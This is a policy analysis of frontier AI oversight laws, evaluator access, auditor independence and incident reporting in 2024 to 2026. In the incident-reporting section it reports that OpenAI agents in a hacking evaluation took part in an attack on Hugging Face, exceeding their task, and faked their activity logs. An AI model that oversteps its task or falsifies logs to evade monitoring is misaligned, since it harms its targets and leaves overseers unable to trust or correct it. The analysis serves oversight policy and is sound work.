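The rule on confirmation has a reasonable purpose, since engineers can be mistaken about systems they don't run, and a company shouldn't have to see a rumour published as a finding. But the rule lets the company decide whether to confirm statements that might embarrass it. Refusals also don't reliably indicate a serious problem, and the more often a company refuses for ordinary reasons, the easier it is to hide a bad refusal among them. Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm 100 statements, 10 of which reveal a serious problem. OpenAI refuses to confirm 8 of those 10, and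 18 of the 90 harmless ones because they contain real secrets. Only 8 of the 26 refusals, or 31%, then conceal a serious problem. If OpenAI refused half of the harmless statements, the figure would fall to 15%.

A neutral person who could see the withheld logs and talk to the engineer could solve much of this problem. She could tell the public whether the refusal concealed anything important, without revealing the secret. The OpenAI committee that will receive Transluce's full findings could do this, but because it is part of OpenAI's own governance, it could not give the public the same assurance.

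### Whether this is "employee-like access"

Many AI safety researchers said the November agreements fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the groups could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees can point out what an evaluator is missing. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

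OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a way to get the company to confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company also said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement AI executives signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi noticed that it did not mention Altman's pledge.

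The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, even though it has every reason to speak well of the arrangement. OpenAI's reply explains why it is starting with less access, but doesn't show that it has delivered what Altman described. The lack of standards is also a weak excuse for the particular limits OpenAI chose, because it didn't need an industry standard to let assessors read Slack or let an employee approach them in confidence.

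The agreements are still a large improvement on most earlier testing. Apollo has four months, compared with SecureBio's four days for GPT-6 Astra, and can study mid-training versions of a model and the records of what that training rewarded. Outsiders who see only a finished model can't do this, however long they have. thezvi argued that OpenAI had not met the pledge, but welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to act.

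Part of the difficulty is that "employee-like access" conflicts with "editorial independence". An employee can read a great deal but can't publish it, and the company can dismiss her if she does. Evaluators want the same access along with an outsider's freedom to write about what they see, a combination that no one at the company has. Altman and OpenAI promised both, though OpenAI's lawyers would understandably resist the combination.

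Evaluators have given up some freedom to publish in return for access. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood saw internal code and published only a broad summary. Transluce can test an internal model if it keeps the results from the public. This exchange can be worthwhile because a company may fix a fault that nobody outside hears about, but it leaves the public relying mostly on the company's word.

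Transluce's final report should help show whether OpenAI means to widen access. Transluce has said it will publish its requests for more access, which ones OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI grants most of the requests, its description of the agreements as a first phase will be easier to believe, while many refusals would support Korbak's view that the company is backing away from the promise.

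## Laws on who must be reviewed and who can stop a release, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI could set the terms for its embedded evaluators because no federal law required it to admit any evaluators. Debra Bowen had much more power in 2007, because California law allowed her to keep a vendor's voting machines out of an election.

A government can have four powers over an AI developer: to demand information, to require an independent audit, to test a model itself, and to block a model's release or withdraw it afterwards. The table shows how far five laws and bills grant each power. An "operation" is one arithmetic step in training a model.

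| Law or bill | Status and threshold | Demand information | Require an audit | Test the model | Block or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026; strictest above 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission can demand documents | Only through a voluntary code of practice, with exceptions | The Commission can test a model or appoint experts to do so | The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses |
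| California SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Safety plans and incident reports | Every year | No | Developers could not release a model with an unreasonable risk of mass harm |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026; above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | No | No | No |
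| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | No | No | No |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committees since July 2026; above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger spenders | Frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Every year, and at least every six months for the largest developers | The government can order an extra outside assessment | Emergency orders |

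The European Union has the widest powers in force, although its AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release. Companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators of their own choosing for the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

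California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Mission Local reports that eight of the state's members of Congress called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which left out the audits and the shutdown requirement. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 only requires companies to disclose their intentions.

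Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that SB 53 requires large developers to describe any third-party involvement in their risk assessments. But a company that used no outsiders could comply by saying so. An analysis for the California State Assembly confirms that the bill set no particular standard for what companies disclose and only required them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

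Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 25 November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of review, one of whether a company keeps its promises and one of whether those promises are good enough.

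| | Compliance audit | Ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need it | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Do the framework and the company's conduct reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Who accredits the reviewer | Nobody, but the reviewer must have shown competence | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
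| Who selects the reviewer | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Who pays | The developer may, but not according to the result | The developer |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| What the developer publishes within 30 days | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |

Developers would therefore still choose and pay their reviewers, as Gujarat's factories did. The bill includes rules meant to offset this for the ongoing assessments. The reviewer, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation (IVO), must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it. It loses its licence if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless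 it had found the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

That last rule gives an IVO a good reason to report bad news, but an IVO could collect fees for years before anyone discovered that it had been too lenient. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether IVOs were still independent, which might reveal a problem sooner.

The bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. It doesn't clearly protect them from lawsuits by developers over harsh reports, which Brundage and colleagues feared. The bill could therefore protect reviewers who were too lenient better than those who were too strict.

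The bill is much stronger on access and redactions than the agreements OpenAI signed in November. The largest developers would have to give an IVO timely access to any staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needs. They could remove trade secrets and security details from the public report, but they would have to describe and justify each removal. If a state or federal attorney general thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary could read the original and decide. In the invented case of Apollo and the nine days without monitoring, an official outside OpenAI could then find out what the company had removed, but the public could not, because the bill exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests.

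California legislators proposed other ways to accredit reviewers in 2025. The 2025 version of SB 813 let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certification was voluntary but gave a developer a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 had AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. Enrolment shows who is working as an auditor but is a much weaker check than a licence that depends on the quality of the work.

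### How much risk is acceptable

An IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures stays the same however useful an aeroplane is. A model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage has an expected loss of $100 billion. If its expected benefits were worth $500 billion, it would pass a simple comparison of the two, and a more useful model could pass with an even higher risk. Strangers would bear most of that risk, even though the developer would receive much of the benefit.

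This test also requires IVOs to estimate benefits, which safety reviewers don't usually do. Two honest IVOs could agree on all of a model's risks and still reach opposite conclusions because one expected the model to cure more diseases.

The IVO cannot stop a release. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A first order lasts up to 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A final order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new written finding. A developer that disobeys could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

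These orders apply only to catastrophic risks, defined as threats of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the government would "see a lot, but still only act on large events". A fault like the Therac-25's, which killed or injured six people one at a time, would fall far below these thresholds.

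### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

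Goyal and colleagues explain this by the narrowness of the definition, which they describe as covering death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, quote enough of the law to check that explanation. An incident has to fit at least one of four descriptions:

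1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury. Nobody reported an injury at Hugging Face.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack caused nothing on this scale.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. OpenAI arguably did lose control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.
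4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This must happen "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

Goyal and colleagues are right about the first three descriptions, but their summary makes the exception for evaluations sound broader than it is. KQED goes further and reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In fact, the law excludes only evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's test was meant to measure how well its models could hack, and Arnold and Llerena think this part of the definition was arguably met.

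In July, when Arnold and Llerena wrote, it was hard to tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They thought the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. According to Mission Local, METR's late August report found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving whoever monitors them. Snow had given the state's view about two weeks before that report.

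The agents' reasons are still in dispute. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the answers to the test, whereas OpenAI reported that most of them already had the right answer. OpenAI's records suggest the agents wrongly believed that the automatic grader also checked their method. An agent could fake a log for either reason, so the legal question does not depend much on which account is right.

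Arnold and Llerena considered the remaining requirement, "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to satisfy. They saw a large gap between an attack that does little financial damage and one that kills dozens of people. But hundreds of agents cooperating in a real attack arguably made such a disaster noticeably more likely. The state's answer is therefore defensible but not certain, and the reason for it is less simple than the evaluation exception.

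A developer must answer these questions itself before deciding whether to report, and it has an incentive to answer them in its own favour. Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are supposed to produce the information that SB 53 requires a company to have before it reports. They propose that companies report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or reveal a security failure. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reason to limit how often companies must file burdensome reports, but SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short summary, so a wider rule would add very little work.

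New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, and Illinois' SB 315 use the same definition, so they would also miss any incident that California's law misses. Arnold and Llerena also criticise limits in some state laws on sharing what companies report about their internal use of AI. If a warning stayed with an Illinois agency, federal officials who needed to act on it might not see it.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the break-in, because its definition includes a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so the bill's 72-hour limit would have required it to report by 23 July. OpenAI published the news on 21 July without that requirement, so the bill would have made more difference by giving the government a legal right to the report.

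OpenAI also told the European Union's AI Office about the break-in, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The company may have done so because the law required it or as a precaution.

Even a good incident-reporting law works only if someone at the company notices the incident. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research calculate in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, using Anthropic's figures, that the company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50. Regular reports are useful because nobody has to recognise an incident first. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report regularly on how much of their research, review and decision-making they have handed to AI agents, and the FRONTIER Act would require the larger developers to summarise the risks of internal use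 every three months.

### Voluntary review in Washington

The federal government tests some models, but only if their developers agree. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI by May 2026. It focuses on national security, including hacking and biological weapons. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts CAISI's independence because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

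CAISI's budget is $15 million, which would be $3 million per company if it were split evenly among five companies and spent on nothing else. Brundage and colleagues thought that auditing a single company at their higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch* for at least $100 million, a figure that also appeared in an early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's legislation.

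In August 2026 the White House briefed a few technology companies on a new framework for voluntary government reviews and told them it would not publish it. According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". There seems to be little reason to keep the rules for entering a security test secret, even if parts of the test itself may need to be. If the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats two companies alike.

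On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord. The Associated Press reported that each company promised internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. The promise of an auditor gives outsiders little assurance until the companies say who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and what the auditor may publish. The FRONTIER Act specifies all three.

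The government has already stopped a model without any of these arrangements. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, which in effect suspended access worldwide. Sexton says officials acted after another company told them about a jailbreak, not after a systematic evaluation. They later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed.

### Whether a release should need approval

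Sexton, who works for the think tank Third Way, wants someone to decide before each launch whether a frontier model is safe, and to block its release if it isn't. He argues that the United States already vets medicines, cars and nuclear technology before they reach the public. He criticises the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone to make this decision. For example, an IVO might report in January and July, while the developer launched two models in between. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would come closer to what he wants. It would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

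Medicines support Sexton's case better than cars do. American regulators don't approve a new car model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that it meets federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it doesn't. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the system for cars, but it adds outside audits. The best reason to prefer approval before release, as with medicines, is that a recall is a poor remedy once an AI model has attacked someone or its weights are public.

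But drug regulators can rely on trials in patients who resemble the eventual users, and nobody has an equally good test for AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A regulator that approved models based on those evaluations would have endorsed dangerous ones.

Suppose developers submit 20 models for approval and two are dangerous. A test that catches half of the dangerous models and wrongly fails a fifth of the others would, on average, block one dangerous model and 3.6 harmless ones, and approve the other dangerous model. Whether this is better than having no approval requirement depends on how much harm the blocked dangerous model would have done and how much is lost through the delays. An approver could also refuse a model because the developer's containment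 was weak or its safety case had an obvious gap, and reviewers can judge both without knowing what the model is really like. Sexton accepts that calling a model safe is an assessment, not a scientific fact, and wants every decision to be temporary and reversible where possible.

Approval could also be very slow. The Food and Drug Administration aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months. Between April and November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If each release had been held for a ten-month review, all four models would still have been waiting in November, and defenders would have had to wait for a model that finds software flaws. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment by not requiring approval before release. Sexton proposes reviewing models throughout their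 development, so that the reviewer already knows most of what matters by launch, and giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. This is plausible, but it needs far more staff than CAISI has.

Sexton concedes that a White House with authority over releases could use it for reasons other than safety. He thinks the Fable 5 order shows that this danger already exists, and asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI the same way. The FRONTIER Act would make a repeat harder. It would require written reasons, let the developer demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and leave the final decision to the courts. It would also bar federal officials from restricting a model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, though they might still restrict it by citing a different reason. The Secretary would still be a political appointee and could act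 even if the Under Secretary, who oversees the expert reviewers, disagreed.

Critics also fear that large firms would gain from mandatory review because they can afford lawyers and auditors that new competitors can't. The sponsors reply that their bill covers only a handful of companies. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, says smaller innovators could spend their time building new technology instead. The fees would be small for the companies that need an IVO. A $1 million audit would be 0.01% of the $10 billion they must have spent on AI to qualify. A delay of several months could hurt a young company much more than the fee, so this objection is stronger against approval before every release than against regular audits. The objection also applies to the voluntary system, in which the White House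 briefed a few invited companies and kept the rules from everyone else.
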